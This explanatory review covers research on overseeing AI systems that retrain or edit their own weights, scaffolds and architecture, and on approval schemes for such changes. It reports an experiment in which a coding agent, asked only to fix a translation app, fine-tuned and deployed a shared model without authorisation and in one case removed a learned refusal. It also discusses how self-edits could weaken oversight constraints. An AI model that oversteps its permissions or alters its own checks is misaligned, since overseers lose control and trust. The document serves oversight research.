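# Methods for overseeing AI systems that modify their own weights or architecture

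## Background: how AI systems change themselves, and two ways to oversee the change

Self-modification is a lasting change to an AI system's weights, architecture or code that the system itself chose or produced. Developers have always changed their models between versions, but more recently researchers have built models that supply part of the change themselves, for instance by writing the text they will train on or specifying which of their layers to alter. This makes oversight harder because a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

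There are two broad approaches to overseeing AI systems that modify themselves. Post-hoc interpretability means explaining a model's inner workings after training or modification, without changing the model. A built-in constraint is a requirement that developers impose through the architecture, training objective or update rule to shape the model's inner workings as they form.

### Weights, architecture and internal states

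A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine how it does this. Its architecture is the structure in which it uses the weights: the layers, their connections and the route information takes.

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, splits a text into words or fragments of words, turns each into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through its layers in order. In the simplest kind of layer the step is

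h′ = φ(Wh + b)

where h is the incoming vector, W and b hold the layer's weights, and φ is a fixed function that keeps a stack of layers from collapsing into one big multiplication. The result, h′, goes on to the next layer. Vectors like h and h′ are the network's internal states; researchers also call them activations, hidden states or representations. An internal state belongs to one input and vanishes once the network has dealt with it, while the weights stay as they are until something overwrites them. Neither comes with labels. An engineer can print out every number in a model and still not know what any of them stands for.

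Training sets a network's weights through repeated small corrections. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss: θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights together and η, the learning rate, controls the size of the adjustment. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model with a smaller set of data. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Here, an update means one change to the weights or architecture, made either by training or by writing in new values directly.

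### Four routes to self-modification

A model can generate its own training data, which an ordinary fine-tuning program then uses to produce new weights. A person can at least read that text, but can't tell from it how it changed the weights. A model can also output weight values that go directly into a network without a training run.

A deployed AI system includes a scaffold of prompts, tools and software that determines when to call the model and what to do with its answer. Rewriting this scaffold leaves the model's weights untouched. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley Gödel Machine, as systems that revise their scaffolds around a fixed language model. Finally, changing the architecture means altering the network's layers or their connections. In neural architecture search,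 a controller program proposes network layouts and uses the performance of the resulting networks to guide its next proposals. The controller is usually a separate program, so it is debatable whether the network has modified itself.

Edits to a model's context, the text it receives along with each question, are a borderline case. In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to rewrite its own context, rewarding each edit by how much it improved performance. On database queries and general question answering, the model outperformed self-evolving setups using the much larger GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training, these edits don't change the model's weights, and deleting the text undoes their effect. But if the scaffold saves the text and reloads it every time, there seems to be little reason for an overseer to treat it differently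 from a change to the code.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Much of the later work on self-written training data builds on SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). In their main experiment, they try to get the content of a short passage into the model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

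1. The model reads the passage, together with an instruction to list several implications of it. What it writes is the self-edit, SE.
2. A fine-tuning program applies the self-edit to a copy of the model, using LoRA: θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage with the passage withheld. Its accuracy is the score.
4. The score trains the writer of edits. For each passage the model produces five self-edits, and the training program keeps the one whose copy scored best. It then fine-tunes the original model to make edits of that kind more likely.

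The last step is a simplified form of reinforcement learning, in which a reward determines which outputs the system learns to repeat. The value of a self-edit depends on the weights it is applied to, a complication that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks. An edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one, so Zweiger and colleagues generated and scored the edits with the current model each time. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a paper on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build their own more capable successors), describes SEAL as two connected learning processes, one that updates the model with the material it has generated and another that improves how it generates that material.

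The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly when it took in one passage at a time and when it took in 200 in a single run.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 32.7 | 32.7 |
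| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage plus its own implications, writer not yet trained | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage plus implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL, after two rounds of training the writer | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The result most often quoted from this work, a rise from 33.5% to 47.0%, is easy to misread because the lower figure is the score after plain fine-tuning on the passage, not the score of an untouched model. That fine-tuning is nearly useless. Of the 13.5 points gained, 6.2 come from having the model restate the passage before training on it, and 7.3 come from the loop that trains the model to write better restatements. Training on the model's own restatements beats training on data from GPT-4.1, a far stronger model at the time, by a slim margin for single passages and a wider one for 200.

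A second experiment gave the model more control. On a small set of visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the self-edit specified how to vary the example puzzles, as well as the learning rate for fine-tuning, the number of passes over the data, and which parts of the text counted towards the loss. The success rate was 20% before the model was trained to write self-edits and 72.5% after. There were only eight test puzzles, though, and the team had picked them because a model of that size could solve them with the right settings.

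SEAL had several limits. As the model made more self-edits, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Scoring each edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it required fine-tuning and testing a whole model. Every passage also needed its own questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions instead, but this would give it some influence over how its edits are scored.

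Later work has given the model more of the decisions. In SEAL, people wrote the instruction for what form a self-edit should take ("list several implications"). Cheong and colleagues had a newer model, Qwen3-8B, write that instruction, and showed it a record of the best and worst instructions so far. Accuracy peaked at 45.1% with the model's instructions, compared with 50.3% for the best instruction written by a person. These figures aren't directly comparable with SEAL's 47.0%, because the model was different and the training data left out the original passage. The model's instructions also soon became very similar, so the search stalled.

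*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses where in the network an update should go. The model reads a passage and selects up to ten of its own layers, and the fine-tuning program alters only those. The reward is r = u − λf, where u measures how well the model learned the new passage, f measures how much it forgot of earlier ones, and λ sets how heavily forgetting counts. The method beat ordinary sequential fine-tuning on both learning and retention.

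For an overseer, the more important difference from SEAL is that updates accumulate even while the model is learning to choose them. For each passage, the program tries ten candidate lists of layers and permanently applies the update from the best one. The updated model then chooses the layers for the next passage. In the final evaluation, the model produces only one list, and the program applies the update without comparing it to any alternative.

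### Where the "self" ends

Suppose a pharmacy runs a language model that answers customers' questions about medicines. Every Friday a developer collects the week's new leaflets and fine-tunes the model on them. Few people would call this self-modification. Now suppose the model picks the leaflets, rewrites them as training text and starts the fine-tuning run on its own. The arithmetic that changes the weights is the same in both cases.

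Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, argues that whether a change counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Koch defines self-modification as a change to a system "produced by the functioning of that system itself" and not solely by outside intervention. A model on its own does not contain the optimiser that adjusts its weights, so if the boundary encloses only the model, fine-tuning is something done to it. If the boundary also includes the training process and whatever starts it, the same fine-tuning may count as self-modification of the larger system. Koch warns that widening the boundary changes which system is being described but does not give the original model any new power.

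This distinction matters because a company could truthfully report that its model never modifies itself while an automated pipeline retrains that model every night on text the model wrote. Although accurate about the weights file, the report would mislead readers about the product. Koch proposes stating the unit of analysis each time and keeping to it.

Koch also distinguishes three things that a modification can change: the rules that produce behaviour (in a neural network, the weights), the mechanism that changes those rules, and the criterion that decides which changes to keep. In SEAL, the self-edit changes the weights of the copy. Training the writer arguably changes the mechanism, since it alters how the system will learn from passages it has not yet met, which is close to Koch's test for a change of mechanism. The researchers set the criterion through the questions they supplied. If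 the model wrote its own test questions, it would set part of the criterion too. Koch finds no uncontroversial case of a current AI system revising its own criterion.

A system can change itself in these ways without representing what it is doing. Koch calls a change "blind" when no internal representation of the thing being changed helps cause it, and a blind change can still be deep. Asking a model to explain its own update therefore cannot replace examining the update.

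The same question of boundaries arises for whole laboratories. By September 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development under human supervision, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described an automated "research intern" that could do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and decided what to deploy. Inventing new methods remained harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported that recent frontier models achieved at most 15% of the gain from a training technique that human researchers had devised.

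### Two approaches to oversight, on one imaginary model

The pharmacy's model from the earlier example now retrains itself every night. Safe doses differ between children and adults, so the pharmacy wants to know whether the model detects when a question is about a child.

In the post-hoc approach, overseers leave the model unchanged and try to read its internal states. They collect a thousand questions, label each one "child" or "adult", run them through the model and record the internal state at some middle layer. They then fit a probe, a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from those states. The simplest probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the internal state, w and b are the probe's own weights, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe sorts new questions correctly, the information can be decoded from that layer, but the model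 may not use it. As Koch notes, a probe establishes at best that an observer can decode something.

A probe answers only the question its makers thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for when they do not know what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of vectors and rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ, with almost all of the a's equal to zero

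It is trained to reconstruct h accurately while using few entries. Each entry is a feature, which ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as "the patient is a child" or "the question mentions alcohol". Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it, and some features match no recognisable concept.

With a built-in constraint, the developers decide in advance where the information will sit. They might reserve one number in the middle layer's internal state for the patient's age group and add a penalty to the training objective: L_total = L_answer + λL_age, where L_age grows whenever the reserved number disagrees with the label. Reading the age group then takes no probe, because the developers already know which number to look at. However, the penalty makes the reserved number correct but doesn't make the model use it.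 The model could store a second copy of the age group elsewhere in the internal state and choose the dose from that.

Nightly retraining can undermine both methods. The overseers fitted their probe to one version of the model. After an update, the same information may lie in a different direction of the vector, and the probe would then give confident wrong answers. The constraint holds only while each night's training run includes the penalty. In SEAL's puzzle experiment, the model chose the learning rate and which parts of the text counted towards the loss. A pharmacy model with that much control over its own training could weaken the penalty without anyone intending it. The developers would have to keep the penalty in a part of the training program that self-edits cannot change.

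## Listing what can change and who must approve it

Before the pharmacy's developers can block the model's access to part of the training program, they need a list of every part of the system that can change. For each part, the list needs to show how visible a change would be, how to undo it and who must approve it.

### Five layers, and what they leave out

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a long-running AI agent (a language model that acts through tools and keeps records between sessions) into five layers. Pretraining, the first stage of training, gives the model its general competence. Post-training shapes its default behaviour, such as what it refuses to do. The self-description is a text file that is loaded into every session and tells the model how to behave. Memory holds what the agent has stored from earlier sessions. The last layer, weight modification, is any fine-tuning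 that the agent helps bring about.

Tallam gives each layer four scores between 0 and 1: how often it changes (μ), how easily people can observe a change (o), how reversible the change is (r) and how strongly it affects everything else (c). A "governance load" combines them:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

The load is high for a layer that changes often, matters a lot, and is hard to undo and to see. The 0.05 keeps the result finite when a layer is almost invisible.

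| Layer | Influence (c) | Visible (o) | Reversible (r) | Changes often (μ) | Load (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Post-training | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Weight modification | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Tallam's main claim is that visibility falls as consequences grow. When the layers in the table are sorted by influence, visibility falls at every step, from the self-description through memory, post-training and pretraining to weight modification. The table lists them in a different order, with the most visible layer in the middle. But Tallam chose these numbers to illustrate the framework and didn't measure them, so the pattern only reflects the claim and is not evidence for it.

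The score for weights also depends heavily on a debatable reversibility rating. Tallam rates weight changes as almost irreversible (r = 0.10), but an operator who saves a copy of the weights before each update can restore them exactly. Raising r to 0.95 lowers the load from 0.90 to 0.05. The reversibility of a weight change therefore depends largely on whether the operator saves copies. Even so, restoring the old weights won't undo what the altered model did while in service, such as the advice it gave or the memories it stored.

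Three of the five layers (pretraining, post-training and later fine-tuning) change the same weights, so fine-tuning can overwrite the results of the other two. An overseer may therefore learn little from a safety evaluation that a company ran after post-training if the model has been retraining itself since.

Tallam's layers have no separate place for the scaffold's code, but *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of coding agents that improve themselves, includes it. The survey sorts what such agents can change into assets (memory, skills, tools and context), architecture and model parameters. "Architecture" here means the scaffold and the way several agents work together, not the layers of a neural network. Those layers belong on the list too. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), an AI agent works inside a network's training run, where it diagnoses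 what the network is failing to learn and changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the network's architecture. The objective and the update rule need their own entries because changing either affects every later update. The tests used to decide whether an update is good enough to keep also need their own entry.

### Undoing one change may not undo its effects

Tallam tested in a small experiment whether restoring an agent's self-description restores its behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and its original description included instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that called for decisive answers with few caveats. In a series of conversations, users then asked the agent for speed and confidence, and it could store memories of these conversations. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories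 in place.

At each stage the agent answered five ambiguous questions about work, such as whether to install an urgent security patch when information was incomplete. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7 for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The average was 2.0 before any change, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the original. The hysteresis ratio is the share of the shift that survived:

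H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A ratio of 0 would mean that the agent went back to its old behaviour completely, and a ratio of 1 that restoring the description had no effect. (Hysteresis is a term from physics for systems whose present state depends on their history as well as on present conditions.)

The figure is weak evidence because it comes from only five questions, one family of models and one automated judge. The experiment also did not include an agent that had the same conversations but kept its original description throughout. The users in those conversations asked for fast answers with few caveats, and one asked the agent to remember this. An agent with an unedited description might have stored the same requests and answered in much the same way. If so, the leftover shift is mostly due to the users' requests rather than the edit.

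In a second pilot, Tallam replaced the users' requests with 50 generic technical questions and answers, and measured how far the agent's responses moved from those of an unedited agent. The ratio for shifts in meaning was 0.78 on GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 on Claude Haiku 4.5. But on GPT-4o-mini, editing the description without adding memories moved the responses about as far (0.153) as restoring the description and leaving the memories in place (0.149). Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't distinguish an effect of memory from a general sensitivity to changes in the text a model receives.

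The weights stayed fixed in both experiments, so restoring the description and also clearing the memories would have given the model its original input and, apart from random variation, its original behaviour. The modest lesson for an overseer is that a plan for undoing a change has to cover everything the system stored while the change was in force. Tallam also recommends reviewing a system as often as its deepest changing layer changes. The pharmacy's model gets new weights every night, so a monthly review of its prompt would be much too infrequent, even if the prompt hadn't changed in a year.

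### An agent that retrained itself without being asked

An ordinary maintenance job can also inadvertently give an AI system permission to change the weights, as happened in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular. Irregular loaded two copies of an open-weights model, which anyone can download and alter, from the same saved weights. One copy worked as a coding agent, and the other powered an application that translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented. The application initially got 0% of the test queries right.

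The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code and local evaluation tools, and also to training tools, the weights and the means to deploy a new version. It decided that the shared model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the result. This replaced the model used by both the application and future instances of the agent.

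Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they were less reliable at completing the update.

The new weights could also bring changes nobody had asked for. Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes reached every service and agent running on the shared model.

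The experiment is weak evidence that agents are inclined to modify themselves, because retraining is a reasonable way to teach a model a language it has never seen, and the researchers had put everything needed within the agent's reach. It is much better evidence of how permissions go wrong. Running a training job and deploying a new version are both normal engineering work, but together they changed the system in a way that no one had separately authorised. Irregular recommends controlling both whether a task may involve changing the model and how the resulting model is evaluated and approved. The list of changeable parts should probably also record what else depends on each part, because a manager who approves a repair to one application may not know that the coding agents run on the same weights.

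### Learning in files or in weights

When the pharmacy's model has to learn about a new medicine, it can fine-tune itself on the leaflet or save a note in a file. The developers can decide which of these it may do. If they build it to learn only by saving notes, overseers have much less work to do interpreting weights.

Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, take this approach. Their agent improves by rewriting its own scaffold, including its tools, its prompts and the rules for what it keeps in view, while the model's weights stay fixed. The editable part starts at about 1,000 lines of code. Beneath it is a protected core of about 20,000 lines that the agent is not supposed to be able to alter. The core keeps a history that the agent can add to but not erase, saves earlier versions of stored data, and contains a "guardian" that decides whether rewritten code takes effect:

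π_new = π′ if G(s, π′) = 1, and otherwise π_new = π_old

Here π′ is the proposed code, s is the current state of the system, and G is the guardian's check, which returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The agent can propose any code, but it can't activate a proposal on its own authority.

In one test, the agent edited itself sixteen times while training a character's combat skills in the online game RuneScape. It wrote a tool that carried out a series of attacks in one go. After repeatedly failing to attack a target, it changed the tool to skip stalled targets and retreat earlier. A developer can read both lessons in the code. If the agent had learned them through fine-tuning, the developer would have had to infer them from the agent's behaviour or internal states.

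The savings were substantial when tasks were repetitive. Exo finished its combat and crafting tasks at 12–53% lower model cost than two other scaffolds, Codex and Pi. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday applications, it cut the cost of new tasks by 61% compared with the same agent without self-editing, and both versions passed 96.9% of them. On game quests, which have little in common, Exo cost more than either Codex or Pi. A weaker model, GPT-5-mini, made few edits and didn't reuse the tools it built.

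Readable code helps only if someone reads it, and Exo's default guardian checks only that the new code builds. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a successful build guarantees neither correct behaviour nor improvement, and suggest that future guardians could show a person each revision and the evidence for it. They also note that restoring old code can't reverse effects outside the system, and that Exo's development configuration, which leaves most files writable, does not enforce the core's protections. An overseer would therefore want to check which configuration a company runs.

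Keeping learning out of the weights may also reduce performance. *SIA-W*, a paper on agents that can change both their scaffold and their weights, reports that changing both beat changing the scaffold alone by 16 percentage points on LawBench, a legal classification task. The weight updates came after the scaffold had matured, which suggests a compromise in which developers let a system learn in files first and allow weight updates only for gains that the files can't deliver. Overseers would then have fewer weight updates to examine.

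### Access to the weights as a permission

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about what a system would need to get around such a restriction by changing its weights entirely on its own. The theorem concerns a finite program that has "complete directed self-modification" and receives no copy of its own code from outside. Such a program can work out and make an edit that puts any new content in any region of its own code, leaves the rest unchanged, and preserves its ability to make further edits of this kind.

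According to the theorem, a program like this must contain a complete description of itself and a mechanism for turning that description back into code.

1. Ask the program to make an empty edit, one that changes nothing. The successor it writes must match the original symbol for symbol, so the program must be able to produce its entire code.
2. It can't do this by storing a literal copy, because a finite text can't contain the whole of itself as a smaller part.
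3. No one supplies the code from outside, so the program must hold a description from which it can rebuild the whole.

A quine is a program that prints its own source code. It stores a template of itself and fills in the template with its own text.

The first step of the proof is open to question because it assumes that a program changes itself by writing out its complete successor. A program that overwrites one number in place needs only the number's location and its new value. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model produces no description of itself, because the optimiser reads and adjusts the weights. SEAL altered its weights without producing anything like a complete one. The theorem also concerns a program that can change any part of itself, but an overseer may have reason to worry about one that can change only a small part.

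The condition that nobody supplies the code is more useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues note that a model given its own weights by an operator needs no internal description, but its self-modification isn't autonomous. They find no established evidence that deployed language models can read and control their own weights, which are far too large to fit in the text a model can take in at once. Even the 27-billion-weight model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) had been given access to its weights.

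With current language models, people grant or withhold access to the weights, sometimes without noticing, as when they leave training tools in a coding agent's workspace. It helps to treat reading the weights, training a copy and replacing the version in service as separate permissions. With an open-weights model, hiding the file achieves little if the agent can download the same model from the internet, but the operator can still control which version goes into service.

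A corollary by Zhang and colleagues holds that a program able to rewrite every part of itself can also rewrite any safety rule stored inside it, along with the code that enforces the rule. Guaranteeing a rule therefore requires enforcing it from outside, somewhere the program can't write. By Zhang and colleagues' own account, that outside enforcement could be hardware or separate software, and Exo's guardian would qualify if its protections held. They also call human oversight a structural necessity and recommend a human veto over self-modification, but the corollary doesn't establish that the enforcer must be human. The case for a human veto has to rest on other grounds, such as accountability or doubts about whether an automatic check covers everything that matters.

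### Whose approval, and for which changes

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson focuses on thresholds, asking how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Irregular's experiment supports looking at configurations, since the same model was more or less likely to propose retraining depending on the tools and alternatives it had. A threshold based only on the model's capability would miss these differences.

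*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) proposes a detailed approval scheme for AI systems that carry out AI research inside a company. Every action would pass through a gateway, which is ordinary software that records what the system does, allows only pre-approved operations and can stop any of them. Before a project begins, human researchers would sort the expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work would go ahead at full speed. People would have to approve a written case for anything harder to reverse, such as a change to the training process or to the evaluations that the next model must pass. Creating or promoting a successor model would always need human sign-off.

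Ginns and colleagues don't want the company to be the only judge. One monitoring model, from the same provider, would check each action before it happens. A second, from a different provider, would have to approve everything that isn't routine and would report to an independent external panel. Any monitor could freeze a run, but only a human on that panel could release it. They tested the design on paper against five hypothetical incidents modelled on behaviour from real experiments, and found that it would have stopped three before they took effect. The exercise is useful, but they were testing their own design, and no company has had to operate under it.

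The rule about successors is hard to apply to smaller systems. If every new set of weights counts as a successor, someone at the pharmacy must sign off a model every night, and a system that updates after each passage it reads would need a signature every few minutes. People who approve that many changes will probably stop examining them. If small updates don't count, a system could change a great deal through many updates that were each too small to need approval. People could instead approve a standing limit on how far the model may move from a version they have examined, and leave individual updates within that limit to automatic tests.

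Ginns and colleagues designed their scheme for AI research inside a company, so the pharmacy would need its own rules. The table gives one plausible version. Changes to the training objective and the tests need the strictest approval, even though they are easy for people to read, because a bad one could let every later update through.

| What can change | What a reviewer can see | What undoing it involves | Who approves it |
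|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and self-description | The full text | Restoring the old text and checking memories stored since | A developer |
| Memory | The entries, but not how much each one matters | Restoring a dated copy | Automatic filters, with a developer checking samples |
| Scaffold code | The full code | Restoring the old version; effects on customers remain | A second developer, after tests |
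| Weights | Behaviour, and whatever interpretability tools can recover | Restoring a saved copy | Automatic tests within a standing limit; beyond it, a pharmacist and a developer |
| Network architecture | The new layout, but not its effects | Restoring the earlier model | A pharmacist and a developer, after a full evaluation |
| Training objective, update rule and tests | The full text and code | Restoring them and re-examining every model trained or accepted since | Someone outside the team that runs the model |

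## Explaining a weight edit that a model wrote itself

A reviewer can read a new prompt or new scaffold code, but a weight update is normally just a file of numbers. In November 2026, several research groups had language models write short, readable programs that change chosen weights without any training. The overseer then knows exactly what changed and only has to work out what the change does. Post-hoc interpretability is unlikely to get a much easier case, so this is a good test of how much it can explain.

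### How a model edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion weights, to get better at competition mathematics by changing itself.

1. The model answers 256 practice problems. The researchers' program grades the answers and reports how many were right, how many ran out of tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and how many of those ended in repeated text.
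2. The model then works in turns. In each turn it writes a short rationale and does one thing. It can run Python code that reads or replaces weights, answer practice problems with the old weights, the edited ones or both, or record its internal states on texts of its choice.
3. The session ends when the model has used its 20 runs of the network or reached a limit on time or turns. Any edit it has saved counts as its submission. If no edit helps, its instructions are to leave none.

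The model doing the editing keeps its original weights throughout, and only the test runs use the edited ones, so a bad edit can't damage the reasoning the model needs to correct it.

The Python session blocks optimisers and gradients, the slopes that training uses to decide how to adjust each weight, so every new value has to come from a rule the model wrote. The model also may not edit the table that turns tokens into vectors, or the final normalisation and output layer, which turn the last internal state into a choice of next token. It may not multiply a whole block of weights by one number, because this would act like a change to the sampling temperature, which sets how random the output is. These restrictions prevent confounds in the experiment but don't protect any particular behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests.

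In later sessions, Fan and colleagues reserved 300 practice problems that the model could neither read nor use. Before the model could submit an edit, their program tested the edit once on 256 of these problems. The model then chose whether to submit the edit or withdraw it. The researchers also sealed the Python session. In the earlier sessions, nothing had stopped the model's code from reading other files, so they checked all 573 code runs and found none that had opened a stored weight file or a held-out problem.

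### An edit that weakens one direction

In one early session, 80.5% of the model's practice answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of the answers it finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it didn't stop in time. It compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers, and first edited late layers, where the two differed most. Most of its tests showed that these edits hurt. It then moved to layer 8 of 64, averaged the internal states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones, and took the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1. This vector, u, is the direction in which unfinished answers differ from finished ones. The final edit changed the two matrices through which layer 8 adds its results to the internal state:

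W′ = W − 0.05 uuᵀW

The term uuᵀW is the part of W's output that lies along u, so the edit shrinks that part by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, let u = (1, 0) and W = diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

- uuᵀ = diag(1, 0), which keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second.
- uuᵀW = diag(2, 0), the part of W that writes along u.
- 0.05 uuᵀW = diag(0.1, 0).
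- W′ = diag(2, 1) − diag(0.1, 0) = diag(1.9, 1).

For the input (3, 4), the original matrix gives (6, 4) and the edited one gives (5.7, 4). In a real model, u doesn't line up with a single coordinate, so the edit can slightly change nearly every number in the matrix. The edit is still rank-one, meaning a single direction and one number per column describe the whole change.

The formula is clear, but the meaning of u is less so. Unfinished answers may also come from harder problems or particular kinds of problem, and u would pick up those differences too. The gap between finished and unfinished answers was widest in the late layers, yet editing those layers to push against it made the model worse. As with a probe, a direction that distinguishes two cases needn't be one the model uses to produce them.

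### Testing the edit on matched answers

To measure an edit, Fan and colleagues have both versions of the model answer the same problems with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in sampling). For each problem i, dᵢ is the share of answers the edited model gets right minus the share the unedited model gets right. Over m problems, the estimated gain and its standard error are

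δ = (1/m) Σ dᵢ

SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) ]

Suppose each version answers four problems four times, and the differences in score are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.25. The mean is 0.25. The deviations from it are 0.25, 0, −0.25 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.125. Dividing by 4 × 3 = 12 gives about 0.0104, and the square root of that, about 0.10, is the standard error. With only four problems, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so the edit may have done nothing, even though a gain of about 2.4 standard errors would often count as a real effect.

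Pairing the answers removes the effect of some problems being harder than others. Averaging within each problem keeps eight answers to the same question from counting as independent evidence. But generation isn't exactly reproducible even with a fixed seed, so a single answer changing from wrong to right doesn't prove that the edit fixed it.

On 39 practice problems, the layer-8 edit raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 problems that no session had seen, with eight answers each, it raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%. If the edit had no effect, a gain at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable because the practice tests allowed 4,096 tokens per answer and the final test allowed 16,384. Still, a model that tries many edits and keeps the one that scores best will tend to overestimate that edit's gain.

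### Eight sessions with the reserved check

After adding the reserved problems, Fan and colleagues ran eight sessions on the 27B model. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. In three of those five, everything it tried had failed its own tests, and in the other two the check showed a gain of only 0.2 points.

| Session | What the model changed | Gain on reserved problems (points) | Gain on 490 unseen problems (points) |
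|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Subtracted five times the part of layer 63's output along one direction | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The largest gain, from 57.2% to 63.8%, thus came from adding the same number to the time-step bias throughout the network, not from the layer-8 edit. Three-quarters of the model's layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text so far. According to the model, raising the bias makes that summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens did fall, from 33.6% to 26.1%. This 7.5-point drop is close to the 6.6-point gain in accuracy, which suggests that most of the improvement came from finishing more answers.

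The reserved check was only a rough guide. Sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on it, with a standard error of 1.2, but on the unseen problems session 1 gained 0.5 points and session 8 gained 6.6. The check also used the shorter token limit.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. This is true, but it is weaker evidence of continuing self-improvement than it sounds, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The sessions differed only in their random seed, so three unequal gains would occur in rising order by chance one time in six.

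In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion weights proposes one or two edits at a time in a fixed format. The program keeps them only if the edited model solves enough additional questions over two batches without doing worse on either. The next round starts from the new weights, so the edits build on one another. An overseer of such a system would have a readable list of edits but would still have to work out their combined effect.

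Smaller models in the same family did badly at editing themselves. The 2B model made no edit, and its reasoning described it as a text model without actual weights. The 4B model changed 240 blocks of weights and withdrew all the changes only at the end, although the edited version had solved nothing in any test. The 9B model submitted its edit, and its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to 0%. It had mostly added random noise to its last layers and had tested the result only on problems it already got wrong. Those tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy, so a test set for weight edits needs many questions that the model currently answers correctly.

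### Repairing a damaged copy

An explanation of a natural failure is hard to judge because nobody knows the true cause, so Fan and colleagues deliberately caused a failure. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of a matrix in layer 30 with large random numbers, and the copy then solved none of its test problems. They told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupt.

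The model divided the largest weight by the median weight in each of the matrices through which most layers write their output. The result was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162 for any other. The model then capped extreme weights at 15 times the median. This raised the copy's accuracy on 200 unseen problems from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. The model had worked only with text, but the repair also raised accuracy over six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original.

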